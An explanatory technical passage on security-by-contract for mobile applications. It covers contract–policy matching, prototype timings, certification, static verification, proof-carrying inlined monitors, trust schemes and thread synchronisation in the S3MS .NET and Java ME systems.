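Simulation is stricter than inclusion and sometimes rejects a contract that is compatible with the policy. In Massacci and Siahaan's example, the contract has a single transition with the condition "https or http". The policy allows the same calls, but its automaton has separate transitions for https and http, both leading to the same state. Neither transition alone covers "https or http", so simulation rejects the contract. Inclusion accepts it because both automata allow the same traces.

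They normalise the automata by merging all transitions that link the same two states into one, joining the conditions with "or". The https and http transitions become one, and simulation then accepts the contract. They claim that once both automata are normalised, checking the conditions always gives the same answer as checking the individual calls.

Simulation can reject a contract that complies with the policy, even after normalising, because the policy may send calls covered by one contract transition to different states. Suppose a policy forbids an application from opening the contact list after it has used an unencrypted connection. An https connection leaves the policy in its initial state, and any other connection moves it to a state in which the application can't open the list. A contract that allows any connection but never opens the list complies with this policy. But simulation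 rejects it, because neither the policy's condition for https nor its condition for other addresses covers the contract's single transition for all connections. The policy's two transitions can't be merged because they lead to different states. Simulation would accept the contract if it had separate transitions for the two kinds of connection, but normalising would merge them.

If the phone wrongly rejects a contract, the application runs with a monitor it does not need, which makes it slower but no less safe for the phone's owner.

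Simulation offers little benefit for ConSpec. ConSpec policies are deterministic by design, and Massacci and Siahaan say that phone policies are naturally deterministic because the owner should have a clear idea of what to allow. They also point out that simulation lets the phone use the same automaton for matching and monitoring, without keeping a complement as well. But the complement of a ConSpec policy has the same states and transitions as the original, so this saves little.

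Simulation also needs more memory, because the program builds a graph of all possible moves before it searches. Simulation's worst-case time grows faster than the size of the product.

### Nine pairs on a desktop and a phone

Massacci and Siahaan tested the inclusion matcher on nine pairs of rules. They ran it on a desktop PC with a 3.4 GHz processor and on an HTC P3600, a Windows Mobile phone with a 400 MHz processor and 64 MB of working memory. The times below are averages of ten runs. Three pairs appear only under their file labels because the researchers did not describe those rules in words.

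| Contract | Policy | Result | Desktop (s) | Phone (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "size 100 512" | "size 10 1024" | match | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| receives at most 512 KB | receives at most 1024 KB | match | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| registers no incoming connections | registers at most one at a time | match | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| creates no data stores | creates no shared data stores | match | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| no connections after opening the contact list | only https connections after it | match | 4.7 | 4.1 |
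| "2hard" | "2hard" | no match | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| http connections | https connections only | no match | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| "3hard" | "3hard" | no match | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| sends no SMS | sends at most 100 SMS | match | 9.3 | 11.3 |

The phone took about 4 seconds for each of the eight ordinary pairs. Massacci and Siahaan write that it was slower than the desktop on every pair, but it was slightly faster on the contact-list pair. They considered the total time manageable for a user. A contract has several rules, so the times add up if the phone checks each rule separately, as the prototype did. The five ordinary pairs that matched took 20.4 seconds together, which is a noticeable wait before an application starts.

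Much of the 4 seconds probably went to fixed overhead, such as starting the program and loading the solver, rather than to searching. The phone's processor ran at less than an eighth of the desktop's clock speed, yet on most pairs the phone took less than twice as long. The pairs were also tiny, with two or three states in each automaton. A finished product could have done the fixed work once for the whole contract.

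The last pair was the researchers' stress test. The policy automaton has 102 states, one for each count from 0 to 100 and one for errors. The contract allows no messages at all, so the policy's counter stays at zero as long as the application keeps the contract. A search that followed only traces that keep the contract would need to visit just one pair of states. The prototype visited 102, which suggests that it kept following paths on which the contract was already broken. Massacci and Siahaan's theoretical report describes a product that leaves those paths out, so this check may need less than the 11.3 seconds the prototype took.

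Further desktop tests with message limits point the same way. The researchers combined contracts and policies that allow 0, 1, 10 or 100 messages:

| Contract | Policy | Result | Desktop (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 messages | 0 messages | match | 2.4 |
| 0 messages | 10 messages | match | 3.2 |
| 10 messages | 10 messages | match | 3.8 |
| 100 messages | 0 messages | no match | 8.8 |
| 0 messages | 100 messages | match | 9.3 |
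| 100 messages | 100 messages | match | 15.2 |

In the fourth row, the contract allows 100 messages and the policy allows none, so the first message is a counterexample. The check still took almost as long as the reverse case. In these tests, the time depended mainly on the size of the automata and much less on how easy the question was.

Policies with larger counters take longer to check. On the phone, increasing the number of states from a handful to 102 added about 7 seconds. If the time kept growing at that rate, checking a limit of 1000 bytes on network traffic, which needs 1002 states, would take well over a minute. It might take even longer, because one call can raise the byte count by any amount, which requires many more transitions than counting messages one at a time.

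None of the nine pairs tests a running total of data. The automaton for the 512 KB rule has only two states, one of which is the error state, so it cannot add up several downloads. Unless the call itself supplies the total, the rule can only limit each download separately. This is a much easier test than the running total its description suggests.

The researchers chose the rules to cover the main concerns that studies of mobile users had identified, such as paid services, network connections and private data. Those concerns also included cameras and GPS receivers, but no rule in the tests covers them. The timings also leave out the conversion of ConSpec texts into automata, which took place off the phone. That is reasonable for the policy, which rarely changes. But every application comes with a new contract, so the phone would have to spend more time converting it or rely on someone else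 to convert it correctly.

Simulation took about 2 seconds per ordinary rule on the same type of desktop. The stress test took between 4.4 and 5.5 seconds, depending on which of Massacci and Siahaan's tables is used. Simulation looks faster than inclusion, but the comparison is weak because the two programs ran on different operating systems and used the solver differently. The researchers had not moved the simulation matcher to the phone, and the simulation results omit the contact-list pair without explanation.

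The tests show that a phone with a 400 MHz processor could run the search with a full solver and finish in seconds on small rules. For most of the pairs, the correct answers can be worked out by hand, and the prototype's results agree with them. Massacci and Siahaan designed the search around the phone's limited memory, but they published only running times and the numbers of states and transitions visited, with no figures for memory use. They also give no figures for battery use, although they presented matching partly as a way to save the battery power that monitoring would consume.

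The researchers also wrote all nine contracts themselves, and none describes an actual application. Six of the nine pairs match only because the researchers chose them that way, so the result doesn't show how often the contracts of real applications would match real policies. The value of matching depends heavily on that rate, because every application whose contract doesn't match has to run with a monitor anyway.

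## How can anyone know that an application keeps its contract?

Matching compares a contract with a policy without checking the application's code. A developer could write a contract that allows no text messages and attach it to a program that sends hundreds. The phone would find a match and run the program without a monitor.

Desmet and colleagues write that matching ensures an application complies with the policy whenever it runs, but this is true only if the application keeps its contract. The S3MS researchers proposed four ways to support that assumption: a certifier can inspect the code, a verification tool can analyse it, the developer can build in a monitor, or the developer can attach a proof.

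### A certifier's signature

When a certifier has signed a combined hash of the code and the contract, the inspection happens off the phone, and the phone only has to check the signature. That check takes little computation.

The phone's owner has to trust that the certifier inspected the code competently and kept its signing key secret. The phone cannot repeat the inspection, so it cannot detect a mistake. Certifiers had signed malware even under the old scheme, and judging a program's behaviour is harder than confirming its source.

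The developer pays for the inspection. Because the hash covers the exact code, every new version needs a new signature, and a careful certifier would have to inspect the code again each time.

Desmet and colleagues also describe a variant that skips matching. The certifier has a separate key for each policy, and the phone's administrator installs the key for the policy she wants. A valid signature then shows that the application complies with that policy. This is simple to build, but a developer whose customers use ten different policies would need ten signatures. With a signed contract, one signature is enough, because each phone can match the contract against its own policy.

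If the certifier is wrong, someone has to bear the loss. Dragoni and colleagues treated a signature as accepting responsibility for the code, which suggests that the signer would be liable. The contract would make liability easier to settle, because a signer who vouched that a program opens no connections is plainly wrong if it opens one, while a signer who vouched only for its origin can say that the origin was correct. However, Desmet and colleagues do not discuss liability, and compensation would come only after the damage.

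### Static verification

Static verification tries to prove from the code that no execution can break the contract. S3MS proposed to do this with Spec#, a system from Microsoft Research. *Specification and Verification* (Barnett, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2011) describes Spec# as an extension of the C# programming language, with a compiler that adds run-time checks and a verifier that attempts to prove programs correct. Programmers annotate methods with conditions that must hold when the method starts or ends. These conditions are also called contracts, but they apply to single methods, whereas an S3MS contract covers a whole application.

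According to Aktug and Naliuka, the S3MS approach translates the contract's automaton into Spec# conditions and then runs the verifier. The strict contact-list rule, under which an application opens no connections after it has opened the contact list, shows roughly how this could work:

- The translation adds a variable `opened`, which is false at the start.
- The method that opens the contact list gets the end condition that `opened` is true.
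- The method that opens a connection gets the start condition that `opened` is false.

Wherever the application opens a connection, the verifier must prove that `opened` is false on every path to that point. If it succeeds, the application needs no monitor for this rule and runs at full speed.

Researchers in another European project, Mobius, worked on the same problem for Java. *A Formal Connection between Security Automata and JML Annotations* (2009) shows how to translate automata into the Java Modeling Language, a notation for conditions on Java methods, and proves each step correct.

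Bergsma, a student at the University of Twente, notes that translating the automaton this way annotates only the methods that the automaton mentions. A verifier that checks one method at a time also needs annotations stating what the application's other methods do to `opened`, since one of them may open the contact list indirectly. Bergsma describes writing such annotations by hand as error-prone and time-consuming.

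The method therefore requires skilled work from the developer or the certifier. It also can't handle some contracts, including those that use counters or cover more than one run. A program may be harmless even if the verifier fails to find a proof, because the annotations may be too weak.

Desmet and colleagues consider the analysis too heavy to run on a phone, so it has to happen before the application ships. The result then has to reach the phone in a form the owner can trust. A certifier could run the verifier and sign the result, but the phone would again depend on the certifier. Alternatively, the developer could ship a proof.

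### A monitor that the developer builds in

A developer who cannot prove that a program keeps its contract can use an inlining tool, before shipping the program, to add a monitor that enforces the contract. The phone can also inline a monitor, but that monitor enforces the owner's policy instead.

Aktug and colleagues describe an inliner for Java bytecode, the compiled form in which Java programs ship. It adds a new class whose variables hold the contract's security state. Before each security-relevant call, it inserts code that does the following:

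1. It saves the arguments of the call and the object that the call acts on.
2. It finds out which version of the method the program is about to run, since a Java class can replace a method that it inherits.
3. It evaluates the contract's clause for that method, and ends the program if no guard is true.
4. It puts the saved values back so that the call can go ahead.

For an `AFTER` clause, the inliner adds similar code after the call. For an `EXCEPTIONAL` clause, it adds an error handler that catches the error, runs the check and then passes the error on to the program's own handlers.

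Desmet and colleagues were thinking particularly of old applications. If several developers wrote a program years ago, finding out what it does can take more work than enforcing a limit on it. Inlining before shipping also means that the phone does not have to rewrite a large program, and that the developer can test the rewritten version for the subtle bugs that inlining can introduce.

They also suggest combining inlining with inspection. Suppose a contract requires that an application never use the network and write at most 1000 bytes to disk. A certifier can confirm the network rule by checking that the program has no network code. The number of bytes written may be hard to work out from the code, so the developer inlines a monitor only for the disk limit, and the certifier signs for the whole contract.

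Checking at run time slows the program for its users and may stop it abruptly. A developer who builds in a limit also imposes it on every user. If Beta limited HappyBirthday to five messages a day, its contract could match Alice's policy, but the limit would needlessly block the sixth greeting for a user who allowed ten.

Even with inlining, someone has to check that the monitor is there and works, because a dishonest developer can claim to have built one in without doing so. This is a much narrower problem than checking whether an arbitrary program keeps a contract, and researchers at KTH in Stockholm developed a way for a phone to do the check.

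### Proving that the monitor is there

Aktug and colleagues start from an idealised monitor that runs alongside the program. They call this co-execution. When the program is about to make a security-relevant call a, the contract's automaton first moves from its current state q to q′ = δ(q, a), and then the program makes the call. For a return, the program moves first and the automaton follows. If the automaton has no transition for a call, the co-execution cannot continue. Aktug and colleagues prove that a program complies exactly when every one of its executions has a matching co-execution.

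They then write this monitor into the program as annotations. The monitor keeps its own copy of the security state, g, in "ghost" variables, which exist only for the proof and not at run time. Before each security-relevant call, an annotation updates g as the automaton would. If no guard is true, g becomes undefined, written ⊥. Another annotation asserts that g is defined. These are the level I annotations, and they are valid exactly when the program complies. But proving them valid is as hard as proving compliance directly.

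The level II annotations bring in the monitor that actually runs. If m is the security state that the inlined code keeps in real variables, the annotations assert that g = m at every method call and whenever a method of the application ends. A security-relevant call then has this form:

```
g := δ(g, a)
assert g ≠ ⊥
assert g = m
make the call a
```

Real program variables cannot hold the value ⊥. So if g = m at every security-relevant call, g is never undefined there and the program complies. The phone only has to check that two copies of the state stay equal, instead of working out what the whole program might do.

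Level II requires the method that makes a security-relevant call to also update m, and m must be up to date before every such call. These rules exclude some optimised monitors, such as one that approves a fixed series of calls in a single step, but they let the phone check each method separately.

In general, no algorithm can decide whether annotations like these are valid. For a program that has been through the inliner, checking them is easy for two reasons:

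- **The developer's own code cannot touch m.** The inliner keeps m in a class of its own that the original program knows nothing about. The original instructions also cannot change g, so if g = m before one of them runs, g = m afterwards. The checker does not have to understand these instructions. It only has to confirm that they do not write to m.
- **The inlined blocks are short and follow the contract's text.** They contain no loops. The checker starts from the condition g = m at the end of a block and works backwards, calculating for each instruction what must be true beforehand, which is known as its weakest precondition. The guards for m and g come from the same ConSpec clauses, so the result mostly compares expressions with copies of themselves.

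### A proof that a phone can check

*A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode* (Dam and Lundblad, 2010) turned this into a working system. The developer's tools inline a monitor for the contract and generate a proof made up of assertions about points in the program. The developer ships the code, contract and proof together. The phone matches the contract against its policy, then derives its own ghost monitor from the contract and checks the assertions against that monitor.

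One of their examples is a contract under which an application sends no data over the network after reading the phone's memory. The security state is one boolean, `haveRead`. Before the application opens an outgoing connection, the inlined code tests this variable and ends the program if it is true. The checker knows that the real and the ghost copy were equal when the block started, and considers two cases:

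- If the real `haveRead` is true, the program ends before it reaches the connection, so there is nothing to prove.
- If the real `haveRead` is false, the ghost copy is also false. The contract's guard is therefore true, the ghost monitor allows the connection, and the two copies are still equal.

If a developer left out the test, the program would reach the connection even with `haveRead` set to true. The ghost state would become ⊥ while the real variable was still true. The copies would differ, so the phone would reject the proof.

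The phone has to trust the checker, the standard Java machinery and the program that builds the ghost monitor, but not the developer or the inliner. Since the phone builds the ghost monitor from the contract it has just matched, a developer can't substitute a weaker one. Developers can use their own inliners, for example to make frequent calls faster, as long as the result passes the check. Dam and Lundblad verified their soundness proof with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the proof covers the method and not the software that implements it on the phone.

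They show that their tools can always produce a proof for an inlined program, in time polynomial in the size of the program and the contract. This holds even for malware, because the inlined monitor stops the program before it can break the contract.

The system was tested on two applications. MobileJam reports traffic jams and may connect only to one Yahoo address. Snake is a game that may send scores to a server, but not after it has read the phone's memory. Inlining and proof generation ran on a PC with a 1.83 GHz processor, and checking ran on a Sony Ericsson W810i phone.

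| | MobileJam | Snake |
|---|---|---|
| Security-relevant calls in the code | 4 | 2 |
| Original size | 428.0 KB | 43.7 KB |
| Added by the monitor | 4.8 KB | 1.1 KB |
| Added by the proof | 20.6 KB | 2.6 KB |
| Time to inline | 10.1 s | 8.6 s |
| Time to generate the proof | 4.7 s | 0.8 s |
| Time to check the proof on the phone | 98 ms | 117 ms |

The phone took about a tenth of a second to check each proof. Massacci and Siahaan's matcher took about 4 seconds per rule, although on a different phone. On these figures, checking the code against its contract would add little to the wait for matching. The monitor and the proof together made MobileJam about 6% larger and Snake about 8% larger.

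These are only two applications, and their contracts are simple. MobileJam's requires no memory of earlier calls, and Snake's requires a single boolean. Snake took slightly longer to check than MobileJam, which is ten times its size, so fixed overhead or chance may account for much of the time. Dam and Lundblad guarantee fast checking only for contracts whose conditions avoid difficult arithmetic, and they do not measure how much the monitors slowed the applications.

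### Gaps in the proof

Like the earlier KTH work, the system covers only single-threaded programs. Dam and Lundblad planned to lift this restriction by protecting the monitor's variables with locks. They also exclude reflection, a Java feature that lets a program choose at run time which method to call, because the system has to recognise security-relevant calls in the code. The system doesn't look inside the phone's libraries, so the monitor doesn't detect connections that a library method opens itself.

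The proofs also cover only one run at a time. Weather's contract limits it to one message a day, which needs the `Multisession` scope, and static analysis can't handle that scope either. Weather is Aktug and Naliuka's example of an application that passes matching, yet neither formal method could show that it keeps its contract. Alpha would need a certifier willing to sign without using either method.

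A proof also covers only the methods that the contract lists. In the example above, the contract has a clause for `openDataOutputStream`, but Java ME's `Connector` class offers other ways to open a connection, such as `openOutputStream`. ConSpec does not restrict methods without a clause, so a program could read the phone's memory, send data through `openOutputStream`, and still have a valid proof. The program would comply with the ConSpec text, which allows more than its English description does.

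Finally, the proof does not show that the monitor leaves acceptable behaviour unchanged. A monitor that ended the program at every security-relevant call would pass the check. Dam and Lundblad leave this to the design of each inliner, which is reasonable because developers want their programs to work.

### Trust based on past behaviour

Signatures and proofs both have to exist before the application runs. Costa, Dragoni and colleagues (2010), in *Extending Security-by-Contract with Quantitative Trust on Mobile Devices*, proposed also using the developer's track record. Their system bases its initial trust on the credentials of whoever supplied the contract, then monitors the program and raises or lowers that trust depending on how the program behaves.

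In *Security and Trust* (Martinelli, 2011), the trust level depends on whether the code respects its contract, and it falls when the code does not. If the level is high enough, the phone matches the contract against the policy and, if they match, runs the application while monitoring only the contract. Otherwise it enforces the policy directly.

Suppose a developer publishes harmless applications for a year and earns a high trust level. The developer then releases an update that copies the contact list to the developer's server, but the update's contract still rules out any connection after the application opens the list. The contract matches Alice's policy, so her phone monitors only the contract.

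The monitor will detect the attack. Since L(C) ⊆ L(P), any trace that breaks the policy also breaks the contract, at the same step or earlier. Whether Alice's contacts are safe depends on how the monitor responds. If it cancels the connection, they are safe, but they would have been just as safe with a developer she had never heard of. If it only records the breach, the contacts have leaked before the trust level falls. Martinelli's contrast between "just monitoring" a contract and enforcing a policy suggests that trusted developers get only monitoring.

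Sharing trust levels between phones would help some users. Costa, Lazouski and colleagues (2010), in *Security-by-contract-with-trust for mobile devices*, apply the scheme to marketplaces such as Apple's App Store and Android Market, which could include security reports in their recommendations. The marketplace could then warn other users after the first reports. But an update can reach thousands of phones on the same day, and an attacker can program it to behave well until most of them have installed it. The developer could then start again under another name. Giving new suppliers very little trust would guard against this, but it would also hurt honest newcomers.

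The scheme works better against carelessness. A developer who often makes mistakes in contracts will probably make more, and a falling trust level would give that developer a reason to write better contracts.

The scheme also gives up some of the benefit of matching, which was to run compliant applications without a monitor. The phone could save time by no longer monitoring applications from the most trusted developers, but then it would stop collecting evidence that might show the trust was misplaced.

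A developer's record doesn't help when someone else has altered the application. In *Ask A(n)Droid to Tell You the Odds*, Aldini, La Marra and colleagues extended security-by-contract with estimates of how an app behaves as it runs, partly to detect repackaged apps, which are legitimate apps that someone has modified and redistributed. Such estimates could expose a copied game that sends messages far more often than the original. But like a trust level, they depend on watching the app run, so the game may send some messages before it is detected.

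## What happens when there is no contract or it does not match?

S3MS let an application run under a monitor if it had no contract or its contract failed the match. When the project began, no existing program had a contract, and Desmet and colleagues called support for such programs a "make-or-break feature" of the system.

The project's partners built two versions of the system, one for Microsoft's .NET on Windows Mobile phones and one for Java ME. The two versions put the checks in different places.

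### The route through a .NET phone

One of the project's test applications was a chess game for two phones, which sends each move either as a text message or as 20 bytes over the network. Dam, Jacobs and colleagues print its contract in *Provably correct inline monitoring for multithreaded Java-like programs* (2010). The game stops after 100 moves per player, so the contract is supposed to promise at most 100 messages and 2000 bytes per run. Suppose Bob installs the game on a phone whose policy allows 100 messages per run.

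When Bob starts the game, the application loader receives the request and passes the program to the application deployer. The deployer looks for a signature made with a key that belongs to the phone's own security-by-contract system. A new program has no such signature, so the deployer sends it to the compliance engine, which tries a list of modules until one succeeds. The .NET prototype had three:

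1. The signature module accepts a program that a certifier has signed with its key for the phone's policy.
2. The matching module compares the program's contract with the phone's policy.
3. The inlining module rewrites the program so that it checks its own sensitive calls.

If the chess game has no certifier's signature, it goes on to the second module, where it fails because of an off-by-one error in its contract. The contract allows a message while `smsSent <= 100`, and the count starts at zero and rises by one after each message, so the contract allows 101 messages, one more than Bob's policy. The game therefore runs with a monitor, even though it never sends more than 100 messages.

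Inlining never fails because it can add checks to any program, with or without a contract. It always comes last, since the engine would never reach a module placed after it. The engine tries the other modules first because inlining slows the program down and alters it, which can introduce subtle bugs. The engine accepts new modules, so the .NET prototype could have included a proof checker, but it did not.

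As soon as one module succeeds, the engine signs the program with the phone's key and runs it. The next time Bob opens the game, the deployer finds the signature and starts the game without further checks, so the seconds that Massacci and Siahaan measured for matching delay only the first start. Inlining rewrites the program, which invalidates any signature the developer supplied, and the phone's signature replaces it.

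An approval depends on the policy in force at the time. If Bob later switches to a limit of 20 messages, a program that matched the old policy still has a valid signature, and Desmet and colleagues describe no step that makes the phone check it again. Replacing the phone's key whenever the policy changes would fix this, but every installed program would then have to go through the engine again.

### One policy in two forms

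Desmet and colleagues expected the technical staff of large companies and mobile operators to write most policies. A policy writer uses a program called the Policy Manager, which converts the text into a graph for matching and executable code for monitoring, and sends both to the phone. The graph is the policy's automaton stored as data.

The matcher searches all the states and conditions, so they must be listed explicitly. The monitor only has to compute the next state for the current call, and code is the quickest way to do that.

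The policy writer decides which forms of a policy to supply, and this determines which modules can use it. Some policies can take only one form. For example, a rule that an application may load each image only once needs a list of addresses, which matching cannot handle. The writer can supply the executable form but no graph, so every application without a certifier's signature goes to the inliner.

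The phone keeps its policies in protected storage that applications cannot read. If the phone has a trusted platform module, a chip for protecting keys and other secrets, the hardware enforces this.

The Policy Manager also accepts policies in 2D-LTL, a temporal logic (a notation for statements about the order of events). The two dimensions of 2D-LTL are the sequence of states within one run and the sequence of runs. One operator refers to the previous state in the same run, and another to the final state of the previous run. A 2D-LTL policy can therefore cover an application's history across runs, as a `Multisession` policy does in ConSpec.

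Neither notation suits ordinary users. *An Inline Monitoring System for .NET Mobile Devices* (Dragoni, Massacci and Naliuka, 2008) describes a demonstration on two HTC P3600 phones in which the user picked a ready-made policy for each application from a menu. The choices were any kind of connection, a limited number of messages and megabytes, some access to the mobile data network, and no connections at all. The phone then inlined the checks without outside help.

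In one demonstration, two phones played chess by text message. The phone without the system did not limit the game's messages, while the phone with the system ended the game when it exceeded the message limit. In another, two players downloaded different copies of an online role-playing game and chose the same policy. The malicious copy tried to download large amounts of data in the background and crashed, while the other copy ran normally.

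The menu is still a prompt, but it is easier to answer than the old one. Bob can decide how many messages a chess game should be allowed to send, even if he doesn't know whether its developer is honest.

### Rewriting a call

Desmet, Joosen and colleagues (2009), in *The S3MS.NET Run Time Monitor*, show what the .NET inliner does to a program that sends a text message. It works on the compiled program, but the effect is easier to follow in pseudocode. The original program contains one line:

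```
message.SendSMS()
```

After inlining, it contains these:

```
decision.beforeSendSMS(message)
try
    message.SendSMS()
    decision.afterSendSMS(message)
if an error e occurs
    decision.exceptionalSendSMS(message, e)
    pass e on to the program
```

The three added calls correspond to ConSpec's `BEFORE`, `AFTER` and `EXCEPTIONAL` clauses. They lead to a separate component, the policy decision point, which contains the policy's guards and updates. For a limit of five messages in each run, its first function would look like this:

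```
beforeSendSMS(message):
    if sent < 5
        sent = sent + 1
    else
        raise a security exception
```

For each of the first five messages, the function increases the count and returns, and the program sends the message. At the sixth, the function raises a security exception. The program then jumps to the nearest part of its own code that can handle the exception, skipping the line that sends the message.

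What Bob sees depends on whether the program handles security exceptions. Dragoni and colleagues explain that a program that handles them may be able to continue, or at least tell the user why it is closing. Otherwise, the program terminates. Most older programs would probably terminate, because their developers had no reason to expect that sending a message could raise this exception.

Finding the calls is harder than the example suggests because a method can exist in several versions, which S3MS.NET has to allow for, like the Java inliner of Aktug and colleagues. It inserts a function that looks up the type of the called object at run time and chooses the right check. The algorithm comes from *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, by Vanoverberghe and Piessens, who also proved it correct. Native code and reflection can still bypass inlined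 checks, although the phone edition of .NET did not include the reflection functions.

Some rules are hard to enforce by watching calls, even if the monitor catches every one. Desmet and colleagues note that a policy to limit network traffic must cover every library method that can cause traffic and predict how much each call will use. A single request may set off address lookups and redirects to other sites. The 1000-byte policy from the second section has clauses only for `Socket.Send`, so it limits only the data that an application passes to that method.

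### Why the decision stays outside the program

The inliner of Aktug and colleagues writes the guards and the security state into the program. S3MS.NET inserts only hooks, short calls to the decision component. Desmet and colleagues do not argue for this choice, but the rest of their design suggests reasons for it.

A counter held in a program's memory disappears when the program ends, and other programs cannot see it, so it is enough for the `Session` scope but not for `Multisession` or `Global`. In S3MS.NET, the decision component gets the current state from a separate policy state service, which can keep it for as long as the scope requires.

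The decision component can also query a system information service about the phone. In the Java version, according to Martinelli and colleagues, this service reports the date and time, battery level and processor load. A monitor with access to the clock could enforce Alice's daily limit if the policy language let her query the date.

Keeping the decision separate also simplifies the rewriting. The Policy Manager has already turned the policy into code, so the phone only has to insert similar hooks around each sensitive call. Because the decision component is a library, the program can reach it with ordinary function calls. This avoids most of the constant communication between processes that led Aktug and Naliuka to favour inlining.

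### Java ME: checks inside the platform

An alternative to rewriting every program is to change the platform that runs them. Dragoni and colleagues rejected this for .NET because they would have needed an agreement with Microsoft or Sun, which they expected to be harder to get than any technical solution.

*Enhancing Java ME Security Support with Resource Usage Monitoring*, by Castrucci, Martinelli and colleagues at Italy's National Research Council, describes a prototype that monitors Java ME applications as they run. The researchers modified PhoneME, a Java ME implementation whose source code was available, and ran it on an HTC Universal smartphone under Linux. They added calls to a decision component at the beginning and end of each library method that performs a sensitive action, such as opening a connection or sending a message. If the decision is negative, the method raises a security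 exception instead of doing its normal work.

Midlets run on this system unmodified. The check is part of the library method, so it should run however the program reaches that method, including through another library method. An inlined hook protects only the calls the inliner found in the program. However, somebody has to replace the phone's Java system, which is far easier for a manufacturer or operator than for the phone's owner.

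When standard Java ME prompted the user about a midlet's action, she could approve it once, for the rest of the run, or until she removed the midlet. The last option ended the prompts but also all control over that action. With the monitor, she could limit the action without being prompted.

The Java decision component has two parts. One waits for a sensitive call and evaluates the policy, much as in S3MS.NET. The other runs at regular intervals and checks conditions that don't depend on any call. In one example policy, a midlet that opens a connection to site A must open one to site B within 10 seconds. Otherwise, the monitor interrupts the midlet.

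S3MS.NET's hooks run only when the program makes a call, so they can't enforce this rule, which a program violates by not making one. ConSpec can't express the rule either, because its policies can only forbid calls. Castrucci and colleagues wrote their policies in another language, POLPA, which describes permitted sequences of actions and can include actions by the monitor itself. The monitor still can't force a midlet to connect to site B, but it can stop one that has missed the deadline.

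### What the monitoring costs

The published evidence on speed for .NET consists of remarks in two papers, neither of which gives measurements. In 2008, Desmet and colleagues wrote that preliminary experience with the prototype suggested a small decrease in performance. In 2009, they wrote that inlining itself had added negligible overhead in small benchmarks, and that they had noticed no slowdown in the project's case studies, the chess game and a multiplayer role-playing game.

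The remarks are plausible, because most checks consist of a comparison and an addition, and the inliner leaves all other code unchanged. Drawing a window, for example, has no added overhead unless a policy covers it. The overhead grows with the complexity of the policy.

Dam and colleagues wrote an inliner for Java ME that puts both the checks and the security state inside the program. On a Sony Ericsson W810i, they timed a loop that called an empty method a million times. The policy had one `BEFORE` and one `AFTER` clause for that method, each with two guards. The loop took 407 milliseconds before inlining and 1358 milliseconds afterwards, so the checks added 951 nanoseconds per call.

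The check takes very little time compared with the calls that policies usually cover. Opening a network connection, for example, takes at least several milliseconds, which is thousands of times as long. However, the figure does not transfer directly to S3MS.NET, where the decision component may also have to fetch its state from another service.

Dam and colleagues also inlined policies into four of the project's applications on a PC with a 1.83 GHz processor:

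| Application | Policy | Sensitive calls in the code | Original size | Time to inline | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageExchange | sends only the file the user last approved | 2 | 35.2 KB | 0.56 s | 1.1% |
| Snake | sends no data after reading the phone's memory | 2 | 23.2 KB | 0.48 s | 1.1% |
| MobileJam | connects only to one Yahoo address | 4 | 196.2 KB | 1.80 s | 0.2% |
| BatallaNaval | sends a limited number of text messages | 2 | 81.8 KB | 1.25 s | 0.3% |

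Dam and Lundblad report larger sizes and longer inlining times for Snake and MobileJam, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Inlining would take longer on a phone than in this table, and Desmet and colleagues warn that it can be slow for large applications. But the phone needs to inline each program only once.

These numbers weaken one argument for matching, that it avoids the overhead of monitoring. Massacci and Siahaan's matcher took about 4 seconds per rule on the HTC P3600. At 951 nanoseconds per check, a program would have to make about four million monitored calls before matching one rule saved time. The two measurements come from different phones and platforms, so this estimate is rough, but few phone applications would ever send four million messages or open four million connections.

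Matching also has benefits unrelated to speed. It shows in advance that the application will never hit a limit, so a game will not stop partway through. The program also stays as its developer tested it. This matters most for programs with several threads, because a monitor can change how they behave even when it never blocks a call.

### Threads that share a counter

As the second section showed, two threads can together exceed the 1000-byte limit. If the count is 950 and each thread sends 50 bytes, both can pass the check before either updates the count.

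The usual remedy is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. Dam and colleagues distinguish two ways to use one:

- **Strong synchronisation.** The thread takes the lock before the check and keeps it until the call has finished and the monitor has updated its state. The second thread then has to wait, finds a count of 1000, and may not send.
- **Weak synchronisation.** The thread holds the lock during the check, releases it for the call, and takes it again for the update. Other threads can make sensitive calls in the meantime, so both threads in the example can still pass the check at 950.

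Both S3MS.NET and the Java inliner of 2010 use strong synchronisation, so a slow call can delay sensitive calls in other threads. For example, if a program holds the lock while it waits for an incoming network connection, its other threads cannot make any sensitive call until the connection arrives. S3MS.NET reduces the problem by using separate locks for parts of a policy that share no variables. In the chess game's contract, the byte count and the message count are independent, so a slow network call would not delay a text message.

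Strong synchronisation can deadlock a program. Dam and colleagues give the example of a method at which two threads meet, each waiting until the other has called it too. The first thread takes the lock, calls the method and waits for the second, which can't call the method because it is waiting for the lock. Neither can continue, even though the policy allows what they were trying to do.

Dam and colleagues use three criteria for a correct inliner. As before, B(A) is the set of traces that application A can produce, and L(P) is the set that policy P allows. A′ is the inlined version of A.

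- The inliner is secure if the inlined program always obeys the policy: B(A′) ⊆ L(P).
- It is conservative if it adds no new behaviour: B(A′) ⊆ B(A).
- It is transparent if it preserves all the behaviour that the policy allows: B(A) ∩ L(P) ⊆ B(A′).

The Java inliner of 2010 is secure and conservative but not transparent, because its lock prevents sensitive calls from overlapping. An added lock also removes some possible traces from programs whose threads share data without proper coordination. Java lets the compiler and the processor reorder some operations for speed, which can sometimes change what these threads read, and the lock rules out some of this reordering. Dam and colleagues therefore consider transparency meaningful only for programs that coordinate their threads properly.

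A weaker guarantee has been proved for all programs. Every complete run of the inlined program is either a complete run of the original or a run of the original that stops just before it would have broken the policy. The proof assumes that the policy mentions only methods that never wait for another thread, and that the Java system never raises an internal error, such as running out of memory. If such an error occurs during a check, the inliner ends the program, because the security state might no longer match what the program has done.

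In *Security monitor inlining and certification for multithreaded Java*, Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2014) show that the policies an inliner can enforce without such compromises are exactly the race-free ones. A policy is race-free if the order of concurrent actions does not affect whether it allows them. They present an inliner that is secure, conservative and transparent for every race-free policy, and prove that no inliner can be both secure and transparent for any other policy.

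The limit of five messages in each run is race-free. If two threads each send a message, the count rises by two whichever goes first. The `BEFORE` clause checks and raises the count in one step, so a thread can release the lock after that step, before it sends the message. If the count is already 4, the first thread to take the lock raises the count to 5, and the guard is then false for the second.

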